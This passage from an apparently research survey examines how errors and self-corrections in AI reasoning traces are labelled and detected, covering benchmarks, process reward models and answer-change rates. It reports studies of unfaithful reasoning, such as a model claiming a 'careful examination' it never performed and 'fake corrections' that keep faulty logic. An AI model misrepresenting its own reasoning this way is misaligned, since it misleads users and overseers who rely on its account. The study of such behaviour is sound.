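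Labelling every paragraph would have been too laborious, so GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs into sections, each covering one subtask. An average trace has 16 sections. For each section, annotators with master's or doctoral degrees recorded whether it introduced a new strategy, whether it helped reach the answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained reflection and, if so, whether the reflection was correct. If they found an error, they also noted the step where it began, explained it and wrote a correction.

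He and colleagues judged 67.8% of the reflections useless, but the share of attempted repairs that fail may be lower. They count a reflection as effective if it leads to the right answer, so one that fixes a slip in a trace that later fails for another reason may not count. They also chose traces that automatic checks had flagged as probably wrong, which makes successful repairs rarer than in ordinary use.

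The researchers then asked language models to act as critics and list every wrong section. The best, GPT-4-turbo, had an average F1 of 40.8%. It found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. It located the first error in 57% of traces and at least one error in 69%. Reasoning models did no better. For example, o1-preview scored 27.0%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 37.8%. Critics did worse on longer traces, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models could do.

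Process reward models scored lower overall, though their results depended less on length. The best one gave its lowest score to a wrong section in 49% of traces. That could help a reader decide where to look first, but it is too unreliable to be the only test in a binary search.

The task in DeltaBench is to find every wrong section, but the older convention of finding only the first still affects how researchers describe it. For example, in September 2026, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* listed both ProcessBench and DeltaBench as earliest-error benchmarks.

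### Newer attempts to label repairs

Steps that come after an error are rarely labelled. For *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed examples of traces that stay broken and traces that recover, but found few in public data. They instead had a model, Qwen3-32B, judge the steps, and assembled about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps covering all four possibilities: the trace stays sound, breaks, stays broken or recovers.

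Their scorer estimates two probabilities at each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that step $t$ breaks a sound trace, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it repairs a broken one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the trace is sound after step $t$, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

In one of their examples, a solution needs odd integers whose squares are at most 161 and wrongly includes 13, whose square is 169. The probability that the trace is sound falls to 0.431. The next step calculates the value that 13 would give and excludes 13 because that value is too large. With a break probability of 0.008 and a repair probability of 0.812, the probability that the trace is sound rises to $0.431 \times 0.992 + 0.569 \times 0.812 \approx 0.89$.

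On the judged pairs, repair scores were generally higher where Qwen3-32B had labelled the error as recovered than where it had labelled it as persisting. However, the scorer had little direct training in recognising recoveries. Its step labels came from PRM800K, which ends at the first error, so it must have learned about repair mainly from whether whole solutions ended correctly. It also scores each prefix mostly afresh, carrying little information from one step to the next. The median value of $1 - \alpha_t - \beta_t$ is 0.092, so at the median a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability before a step adds only about 1 point afterwards.

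When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, accuracy fell by 3.3 points in a search that keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step. On ProcessBench, the drop was only 1.3 points. The smaller drop is unsurprising because ProcessBench grades only the first error, so detecting a later repair does little to improve a scorer's result.

*AudioProcessBench* is the clearest recent example of a dataset that labels every step and allows steps after an error to be labelled correct. It has 3,872 traces with 23,497 steps, 41% of which are wrong. But the traces average only six steps, and the labels do not distinguish a step that repairs an error from any other correct step. In the earlier labelling scheme of *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step can also correct a previous mistake, or be a reasonable attempt that leads nowhere.

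Other projects record some of what a full set of labels would need. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) uses one label for checking a result and another for rejecting a line of reasoning and going back. These labels describe behaviour, so abandoning a correct approach gets the same label as abandoning a mistaken one. They would still help a search for the decisive error by showing where a model retracts earlier work, as in trace C.

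*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a labelling prompt in which a judge reads a step and everything after it, then decides whether any later correction fixes a problem that began in that step. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead trains a model to label its own repairs, with one type of step for detecting an error and another for fixing it. This makes repairs easy to find, but the labels may be wrong because the model generates them itself. The detection step also refers to the step just before it, so the format is poorly suited to cases where the model drops an assumption fifty steps after making it.

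*ReasoningLens* (2026) built its test from 130 long traces with inserted errors because natural errors are unevenly distributed across types. It first removed traces that already contained mistakes, which also removed any natural repairs.

### How often annotators agree

Experts often disagree even about where the first error is. In *ProcessBench*, three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. Among the solutions with errors that were kept in the dataset, the first three experts agreed on the location of the first error in 67% of cases for grade-school problems and 48% for the hardest competition problems. They agreed on 80% to 96% of solutions without errors. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three of five experts agreed, so agreement before this filtering was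 lower than these figures suggest.

Some disagreement arises because papers define an error differently. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks one. At three successive points in its training, the *LeanPRM* verifier flagged an error earlier than the *ProcessBench* label in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The stricter rule would explain early flags, but changes in the training data may also have contributed to the increase. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and this introduces other errors. One mathematically sound step was labelled "wrong" because its Lean translation used a library result in a form that the software did not accept.

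The figures for labels after the first error are weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that two people agreed on the positions of wrong steps more than 95% of the time, but the sample included only traces on which two AI annotators had already agreed completely. He and colleagues used three annotators, two reviewers and further spot checks for each trace, and gave some traces to more than one team to measure consistency, but published no agreement rate. None of these studies measured how often two people working independently on a long trace choose the same step as the repair.

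### How the cuts can hide a repair

Step boundaries also affect whether a repair appears in the labels. An annotator could group the lines of the six-step trace in several ways, and could label each group by whether it contains any error or by whether the active derivation is sound at the group's end.

| Groups of lines | Label for any error inside | Label for the state at the end |
|---|---|---|
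| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | right, wrong, right | right, wrong, right |
| 1–2, 3–5, 6 | right, wrong, right | right, right, right |
| 1–3, 4–6 | wrong, wrong | wrong, right |

Although the text is the same under each grouping, the second grouping shows no error when each step is labelled by its state at the end. With the third, marking a step as wrong if it contains any error makes it look as though the model never recovered.

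Long steps are more likely to hide a slip and its repair. The 2024 AIME solutions that Yang and colleagues analysed averaged 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step, while DeltaBench sections average about 280 tokens. Either is long enough for a model to make an arithmetic slip, notice it and fix it. Splitting at every blank line would expose more of these repairs, but not all. Some solutions in *ProcessBench* put several inferences in one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw all the breaks before anyone labelled the steps.

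A binary search can directly use labels for the state at the end of a section, but labels that record any error inside the section are harder to use. DeltaBench partly makes up for this because its annotators also marked the paragraphs where an error begins and where reflection begins. A researcher could use those positions to find sections where a model may have fixed its own mistake, then check the text to see whether it did.

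## Wrong steps that do no harm and right answers from flawed reasoning

A model can reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by repairing the step or without ever noticing the mistake. The reason the mistake did no harm determines whether the trace ends with sound reasoning.

### Five ways to be wrong and still answer correctly

The examples below return to the question of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 (the answer is 47). The last column gives the likely verdict of a checker who tests the trace at some point between the wrong step and the end.

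| Why the answer survives | Example | State at the end | Verdict at a midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model retracts the error | 7 multiples of 15, later corrected to 6 | sound | broken before the correction, sound after it |
| Nothing later uses it | "15 × 8 is 125", then a correct count | sound | depends on what the checker expects the model to use |
| A second error cancels it | 34 + 20 − 7 = 47 | broken | broken |
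| The answer format hides it | 33 + 20 − 7 = 46, or 50 to the nearest ten | broken | broken |
| The claim is true but the reason is bad | 6 multiples of 15, because 33 × 20 ÷ 100 is 6.6 | broken, if reasons count | sound if the checker verifies only the number |

An unused error is hard to judge in a midpoint test because whether it matters depends on text the checker has not reached. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a dragon whose flames reach 1,000 feet and a heroine who can throw a javelin 1,200 feet. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that she must stand at least 1 foot beyond the flames to be safe. An automatic judge called this a mistake, since any distance over 1,000 feet would do. The model never used the extra foot and correctly answered 200. A checker who stopped at the remark could not have known it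 would go unused. A checker who treats every unretracted statement as part of the active derivation would call the trace broken even after reading all of it.

Errors that cancel may have a common cause. Suppose the model divides 100 by 3, 5 and 15 and rounds up where it should round down. It gets 34 + 20 − 7 = 47, the same total that rounding down gives. Correcting only the 34 gives 46, and correcting only the 7 gives 48. Each error is harmless only because of the other, so a checker who judged steps by whether fixing each one alone improves the answer would keep both.

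A multiple-choice test can hide an error when a model rounds its result to the nearest option. If the options are 40, 47, 53 and 60, a model that calculated 46 would probably pick 47. A model can also guess the right answer. To limit guessing, Arcuschin and colleagues used only 215 of their 326 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, leaving out those with yes-or-no or other easily guessed answers.

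In the last row of the table, the count of 6 is correct but the rule behind it is unreliable. For the integers from 1 to 16, the same rule gives 5 × 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.94, which rounds down to 0 although 15 is in the range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar mistake on a Putnam problem that asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. It found a solution for $n = 1$, tried one pair of values for $n = 2$ without success, and claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but the written argument contains no such examination.

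### How often right answers rest on flawed steps

Two groups have had people check the steps of solutions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues did this for *ProcessBench*, with 200 solutions to grade-school problems and 500 from each of three harder sets. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did it for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, with a random sample of right-answer solutions from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives the share of these solutions that contained a flawed step.

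| Problem set | Level | Zheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| MATH | school competitions | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% | 43.4% |

The two columns are not independent evidence, since the teams overlap and used the same problem sets. The solutions also come from 2024 models, so the levels are weak evidence about current models. But both columns rise steeply with difficulty, and Zheng and colleagues found this rise for every model they used.

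Part of this rise would appear even if flawed reasoning reached the right answer no more often on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a flawed attempt has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer on any problem. On an easy problem where 90% of attempts are sound, flawed attempts make up about 1% of the right answers. On a hard problem where only 10% are sound, they make up 47%. Right answers to hard problems deserve more suspicion simply because sound solutions to them are rarer.

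The rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts in solutions with right answers. They allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. Since every answer was right, no error had changed the final answer, and the annotators in effect had to decide which errors were minor. More of the same solutions would probably be marked as flawed under the rules of *ProcessBench*.

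For newer models, the best evidence comes from graded proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects 5,062 proofs by six models on 1,010 competition problems. Its 13 judges, who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked proofs as correct or incorrect under guidelines that allowed small omissions. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 5% of the time, because $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$ is roughly 0.904.

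For 112 problems with a definite final answer, the researchers kept only solutions that got it right, and the judges then graded the argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by about 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for o3, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a valid proof. The two figures for o3 are consistent if the 59.5% covers all its answers, right and wrong, which would mean that roughly three in ten of its right answers had a flawed proof.

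These judges read only the finished solution, not the reasoning trace behind it, so the figures leave out most errors that a model made and corrected while thinking. The figures may also include flaws that the model introduced only when it carelessly wrote up a sound argument.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked more narrowly for steps like the leap about $n = 1$. They took six models' correct answers to the 215 Putnam problems and had a judge model pick out the steps that the stated argument depended on, a procedure designed to exclude unused errors. The judge then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, and the researchers read every response it flagged.

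The flagged shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers had models solve the affected problems again, 65% of the new responses contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Manual review confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases from the 2024 Putnam, which was held after the models' training data ended, so memory of published solutions does not fully explain the shortcuts. The three reasoning models took shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than the three ordinary models from the same developers.

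### Corrections that the model does not announce

The repair in the six-step trace begins with "wait" and mentions the figure it replaces. A model can also correct a mistake without saying so. Arcuschin and colleagues call this a restoration error, a term from a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues.

In one example, Raj has cut some bananas from a tree and left 100 on it. He has eaten 70 and has twice that many left in his basket, and the question is how many were on the tree at first. GPT-4o used $y$ for the number in the basket and wrote $y = 2 \times y$, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote $y = 2 \times 70 = 140$ without mentioning the change, and it reached the correct total of 310.

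An announced correction shows where the repair happens and usually what it replaces. When the correction is silent, the checker has two incompatible statements about $y$ and must work out from the later steps which one the model uses. A checker who treats both as still in force will conclude that the trace never recovers. Assuming that the later statement always replaces the earlier one gives the right verdict here, but it would fail if a model silently replaced a correct value with a wrong one. The step between the two statements, $x - 100 = 70 + y$, is even harder to judge, because it is correct if $y$ is the number of bananas in the basket and wrong if $y$ has to be zero.

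An unmarked repair can also mislead a checker that uses binary search. Trace B, one of the 16-step examples, is broken at steps 3 to 9 and again from step 14. If the text marks the repair at step 10, a checker can start there and find step 14 in three tests. Without any sign of a retraction, the checker will trust the plain search, which returns step 3 instead of step 14.

Silent corrections seem to be rare in short solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues had five models without extended reasoning answer about 23,000 questions in mathematics and physics, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the right answers for restoration errors. It flagged at most 0.12% of the right answers on grade-school problems and between 0.2% and 2.1% on harder material. The researchers report this as a negative result, because the models had probably seen many of the questions in training and may have recalled the answers.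 A wrong step that the model corrected from memory is just as confusing to someone checking the trace, but the rate could differ on unfamiliar problems.

Some of the flags are also doubtful. In one question, a pear costs $90, a pear and an orange together cost $120, and a banana costs the difference between the pear's price and the orange's. DeepSeek V3 calculated 30 − 90 = −60, wrote that a price cannot be negative, and continued with 60. The judge objected that the orange's price should have changed too. But the difference between $30 and $90 is $60, so the orange's price was already right, and the model had mentioned the change of sign.

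Counting announced corrections would not show how common silent ones are. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found that models recover more often when the error is obvious and when the context gives more evidence for the right answer. These conditions affected recoveries with valid reasoning differently from recoveries where the written reasoning stayed invalid, and the researchers concluded that separate mechanisms drive the two.

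### Why scorers overlook harmless errors

*ProcessBench* contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step, and Zhang and colleagues tested how often process reward models find the flaw. Two of the models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Going by the published percentages, the one trained on the human labels of PRM800K located about 174 of the 521 errors, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd, a larger dataset, located about 19.

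Math-Shepherd labels each step by having a model continue the solution from there and checking whether it reaches the right answer. A harmless error often passes this test, so the scorer learns to accept it. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, likewise write that scorers trained only on final answers "can reward useful-but-incorrect steps".

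Better training data removes most of the handicap scorers have in finding errors in solutions with right answers. The best scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, found about 66% of the errors in the 521 flawed solutions with right answers, compared with about 70% for all flawed solutions in *ProcessBench*. Its average across the four problem sets for solutions with right answers was lower, at 58.1%, because that average gives the 7 grade-school solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.

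Jia and colleagues train their scorer on final answers without any continuations, and harmless errors still give it false lessons. Training combines the scorer's error probabilities for the prefixes, $p_t$, into one estimate for the whole trace:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

With a small $\alpha$, the prefixes with the highest error probabilities get most of the weight. The four-step solution that used the factor 2 twice and still reached 14 had scores of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the last two prefixes get 98% of the weight and the estimate for the trace is 0.89. If this solution were in the training data, 0.89 would be treated as far too high because the final answer is right. Training would then mainly lower the last two scores, even though they correctly indicated the error.

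Jia and colleagues tested how much this kind of label noise hurts. They started with 30,000 traces from PRM800K, half of which human annotators had judged free of errors. They replaced some of the error-free traces with flawed ones but kept the label "correct". The scores below are averages over the four parts of *ProcessBench*, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and error-free solutions.

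| Error-free traces replaced | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.31 |
| 5% | 62.43 |
| 10% | 62.42 |
| 15% | 62.81 |
| 20% | 61.95 |

The scorer kept about 96% of its original performance at the highest noise level. Most of the loss came with the first 5% of noise, and the score was higher at 15% noise than at 5%, so the differences among the noisy versions are probably due to chance.

The result is reassuring for problems like those in MATH, where 12% to 19% of right answers had flawed steps, but less so for Olympiad problems, where the share was 27% to 52%. Jia and colleagues also do not say that the flawed replacements reached right answers. If the replacements contained ordinary errors, similar errors would remain in the traces labelled wrong, and the scorer could still learn from those. Errors that tend to be harmless would appear mostly in traces labelled right, so the scorer would have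 fewer chances to learn to score them as errors.

### Whether a harmless error matters

There is a good case for ignoring harmless errors when someone needs only the answer. Zhang and colleagues had scorers choose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven test sets. A scorer trained on labels from continuations chose a right answer 65.9% of the time, and one trained on human labels did so 64.9% of the time. The scorer trained on human labels was much better at finding wrong steps, with an average F1 of 56.5 on *ProcessBench* against 40.1, but this did not help it choose answers. Zhang and colleagues consider the test flawed because it rewards a scorer for accepting bad reasoning, but that matters little to a user who will never read the reasoning.

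Even for proofs, where the reasoning itself is graded, researchers disagree about whether to accept small flaws. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses a model to grade proofs and counts a proof with one or two minor local defects as solved. A panel of IMO medallists agreed with the model's verdict on 48 of 50 proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) accepts only proofs with full marks, 7 out of 7. Also accepting proofs with 6 marks changed the measured accuracy of most of the models it tested as graders.

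A grader can tolerate minor defects only if it can tell which ones are minor. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) argues that a model that finds a gap in a proof often cannot tell how serious the gap is or whether it can be fixed. A grader working from a list of expected results is at particular risk of giving credit for true claims with bad reasons. In one case in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a small model with a marking scheme gave full marks in all 16 attempts to a proof that a human had given 2 out of 7. Without the scheme, its average score for the proof was 1.94. The larger models in the study did not have this problem.

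The dispute is harder to settle for training. Zheng and colleagues take their rates as a sign that rewarding only final answers has a basic limitation. Arcuschin and colleagues expect illogical shortcuts to persist under such rewards unless training methods change. However, the reasoning models in their study had mostly learned from such rewards and took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary models. This is evidence against the idea that the rewards must make reasoning worse, but it does not show that they improved it, because reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in other ways too.

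Wang and colleagues raise a more specific worry about models trained on their own successful solutions. Developers often sample many attempts at a problem and keep those with the right answer. Each extra attempt is another chance to reach that answer by luck, and if the model cannot really solve the problem, the lucky attempts may be the only ones kept.

Harmless errors complicate the search for the decisive error mainly in traces that end in a wrong answer. If the unused "15 × 8 is 125" came before a miscount of the multiples of 3, an annotator who marks only the first error would stop at the multiplication, and the answer would still be wrong after correcting it.

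## How often models change their answers in undisturbed traces

How often a binary search fails depends on how many times a trace goes wrong and recovers. Few traces have labels that show this directly, so researchers have mostly counted how often a model's final answer differs from its first. In unaltered traces, it seldom does. Models probably make most of their corrections before proposing any answer.

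### From the first candidate answer to the last

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model read every trace and recorded each line that answered the question or was one trivial calculation away from an answer. Four people checked 426 of these candidate answers, from 100 traces, and accepted 94%.

Over 90% of reflections between successive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%.

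These are shares of reflections, and one trace can contain many. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.94 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, so 100 traces contain about 594 reflections after the first answers. Its accuracy rose from 92.2% for the first answer to 97.4% for the final one, so at least 5 in 100 traces went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. Correcting a mistake in fewer than 1% of reflections is enough to produce that gain.

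The same subtraction gives a minimum recovery rate for Qwen3-8B on each problem set:

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | at least 67% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | at least 28% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | at least 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | at least 9% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | at least 2% |

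The true rates could be higher, because traces that went from right to wrong cancel part of the gain. But the MATH500 figure may be too high. Only 7.8% of first answers there counted as wrong, and about 6% of extracted candidates were faulty in the human check, so some apparent recoveries may be extraction errors.

Averaged over the five problem sets, the text after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This text took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. Accuracy fell in a few cases. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its traces) dropped from 53.3% to 52.1% on AIME 2024.

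Training on examples of successful correction did not make recovery more likely. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on sets of traces, varying the share of problems that came with a corrected answer from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% and did not tend to rise with that share.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted distinct answers in about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one answer, 8% to 12% contained two, and 3% to 4% contained three or more. On the 2026 AIME, 4 of 111 Qwen3-32B traces contained more than one answer.

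These counts are probably too low. Cheng and colleagues left out tentative guesses, such as "maybe the answer is 5", and traces that had not finished within 32,768 tokens. A trace that goes from 46 to 47 and back to 46 also contains only two distinct answers, although the answer changed twice.

The same traces suggest that "wait" is a poor sign of a changed answer. "Wait", "but" or a similar word directly followed 52% to 62% of non-final answers, yet most traces returned to the answer they already had.

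### When later solutions are worse

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *FoE* that later solutions in a trace more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. They compared a model's first full solution with the later ones in the same trace, using five open-weight models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They excluded cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. Of the remaining cases, 13.0% to 21.2% went from right to wrong, and 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right. In the rest, both were wrong.

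The last group makes up 75.4% to 82.8% of the remaining cases. Jiang and colleagues misread this share as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but the remaining cases also include traces whose first solution was right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 87.0 of every 100 remaining cases began with a wrong solution, and 7.1 of those 87.0 recovered, a rate of about 8%. The chance of staying wrong was therefore about 92%, not the 79.9% in the table. Across all ten combinations of model and problem set, the recovery rate runs from about 1% to 8%.

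The chance of losing a right answer is harder to work out because it depends on the cases that Jiang and colleagues left out, in which both solutions were right. Their accuracy scores allow a rough estimate. Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% on AIME 2025, so 38.9 of every 100 traces ended with a wrong answer. If the comparison covers every trace and the later solutions determine the final answer, those 38.9 traces make up 94.6% of the cases that were kept. This gives about 41.1 cases kept and 58.9 left out. Of the 41.1, about 6.4 lost a right answer and 2.2 gained one.

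On those assumptions, the first solutions were right 65.3% of the time, and later reasoning cost Qwen3-8B about 4 points. Kang and colleagues tested the same model on the same problems and found a gain of about 3 points. The two studies also share a second model:

| Model on AIME 2025 | Kang and colleagues, first to final | Jiang and colleagues, estimated first to reported final |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% to 70.8% | 65.3% to 61.1% |
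| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.8% to 35.4% | 51.6% to 43.3% |

Both studies imply that most wrong first answers to these problems stay wrong. They differ on whether the changes that do occur help or harm, and part of that difference may come from whether they compare solutions or compare first and final answers. A model can work through a second solution, get it wrong, and still go back to its first answer. Comparing solutions may count that as a loss, even though the final answer is the same as the first.

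A length limit may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues stopped each response at 16,000 tokens in their main experiments, whereas Kang and colleagues report an average of 22,998 tokens for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. If the same limit applied when Jiang and colleagues compared solutions, it would have cut off many traces, some partway through a later solution.

The best evidence on the size of the harm comes from Jiang and colleagues, who removed most of the later reasoning. They interrupted the model at intervals, asked for its answer in several ways, and ended the trace once the replies agreed. Across seven models and five problem sets, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, for example, went from 61.1% to 61.3%. If later solutions lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points, removing them should have raised it by much more than 0.2. The rule does not always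 stop a trace exactly where the first solution ends, so the test isn't conclusive, but it makes a large harm unlikely.

Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions were fragile even when they were correct. They cut Qwen3-8B's correct solutions at various points and sampled 100 new endings from each cut. On average, 0.7% of the endings were wrong for first solutions, compared with about 18% for later ones. Only some traces have more than one solution, though, so the two groups contain different problems, which may explain some of the gap.

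### Errors that grow out of other errors

An error in a long trace often leads to more errors. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a spinner shows one of four letters on each spin, and the problem concerns the number of spins needed to see all four. The model wrongly assumes that the letters are equally likely. This leads it to miscalculate the expected number of spins, and therefore the expected time, as well as how often one letter appears and the probability that a given number of spins will be enough.

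To map such dependencies, Jiang and colleagues had a language model find every error in a solution. For each error, a model then looked back through the earlier ones, nearest first, and rated from 1 to 5 how directly each had led to it. The first earlier error to score at least 4 became its parent. An error without a parent is a root, and a root and its descendants form a tree. The model's decisions matched those of human experts for 94% of 500 pairs of errors.

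For Qwen3-8B, the averages were:

| Problem set | Trees in the first solution | Errors per tree | Trees in a later solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| GPQA | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| MATH500 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

A first solution to an AIME problem thus contains roughly 49 errors in about seven trees. Most trees can't lead to a wrong final answer, because Qwen3-8B answered 95.9% of the MATH500 problems correctly even though its first solutions contained about four trees each. The model must have repaired most of those errors or never relied on them. The number of trees also depends on the rule that each error has only one parent. If a wrong total combines two unrelated mistakes, it joins the tree of just one of them.

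Jiang and colleagues then corrected selected errors to see which mattered most. When they corrected an error but left the one that had caused it, the uncorrected error produced a new one within 15 steps in 84.2% of cases. In another experiment, they copied a trace at the point where a small tree of errors had formed, corrected the root in one copy, and let both continue. The tree in the corrected copy had 0.42 times as many errors as the tree in the other copy. Correcting the root did not completely stop the growth, perhaps because the errors the root had already caused were still in the text.

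This favours binary search. An error that follows from another active error cannot be at a crossing, so a search that judges every step correctly will usually return a root. But if seven trees overlap, the trace may have only one crossing, at the root of the earliest one.

### Corrections that leave the error in place

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B could fix its early errors when told that something was wrong. They inserted this warning at different points in the trace and sorted the responses into three groups. In a true correction, the model found the error and fixed it. In a fake correction, it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic. In a refusal, it denied the error or left it in place.

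| Response | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | about 5% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

The errors all came from the first fifth of the trace, so they were far back in the text by the time the model reached a later solution. The decline may therefore reflect how far back an error was as much as how many solutions followed it. These percentages also don't measure how often models correct themselves unprompted, because the prompt contributed to the corrections.

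Fake corrections are a particular problem when checking the active derivation. Suppose the model in the six-step trace had written "wait, there are 6 multiples of 15" and then subtracted 7 anyway. A checker who trusted the stated correction would mark the trace as sound from that point, and a search could then wrongly place the break at the subtraction.

### Repairs before the first answer

Comparing complete answers misses every correction a model makes before its first candidate answer. In Kang and colleagues' traces from Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the first candidate answer came after about 77% of the tokens. Cheng and colleagues likewise studied only what happens directly after an answer, but they note that models may also backtrack in the working between answers.

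Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided 1,260 traces into sentences or parts of sentences and had language models label how each piece related to earlier ones, including whether it checked or contradicted them. The traces covered competition mathematics, science questions and arguments about public policy. On average, a trace contained 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 checks of a complete answer.

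When the model explicitly corrected a recent step, the new statement was more likely than the old one to be right and far more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. Lee and colleagues also found that the reasoning models did not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. The automatic labels are imperfect, particularly those for the links between steps, which scored an F1 of 0.646 against human labels.

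The largest count of local backtracking comes from Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*. They generated 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems, treated every line as a step, and used the same model with reasoning turned off to score how strongly each line backtracked. At a moderate threshold, 77% to 84% of traces with right answers and about 98% of those with wrong answers contained at least one backtrack.

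The first moderate backtrack usually came early. In traces that answered the 2024 problems correctly, its median position was around 2,500 words, while the median length of all traces was 7,309 words. Kang and colleagues found that the same model, on the same problems, first produced a candidate answer about three quarters of the way through, so most of these backtracks probably happened before the model had an answer to change.

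Backtracks also came in clusters, so counting them overstates the number of separate repairs. In one trace, the model concluded that an equation had no solution, noticed that this contradicted a theorem, suspected an earlier mistake, and traced it to an expansion. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted four moderate backtracks in four consecutive lines, all about the same problem. The model was right to suspect a mistake, but its final answer was still 134 instead of the correct 110.

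Complete changes of strategy are much rarer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found them in 6.3% of more than a million traces, mostly from small models. They counted a shift only if the text contained an explicit cue and the model changed its plan. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. When they compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8, so more than half of it arose because shifts were more common on harder problems.

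Their results are weaker evidence about large reasoning models, because the DeepSeek-R1 traces were probably shorter than the ones it normally writes. The model scored only 54% on MATH500 in traces without a shift, while a later version got 95% of its first answers right in Kang and colleagues' data.

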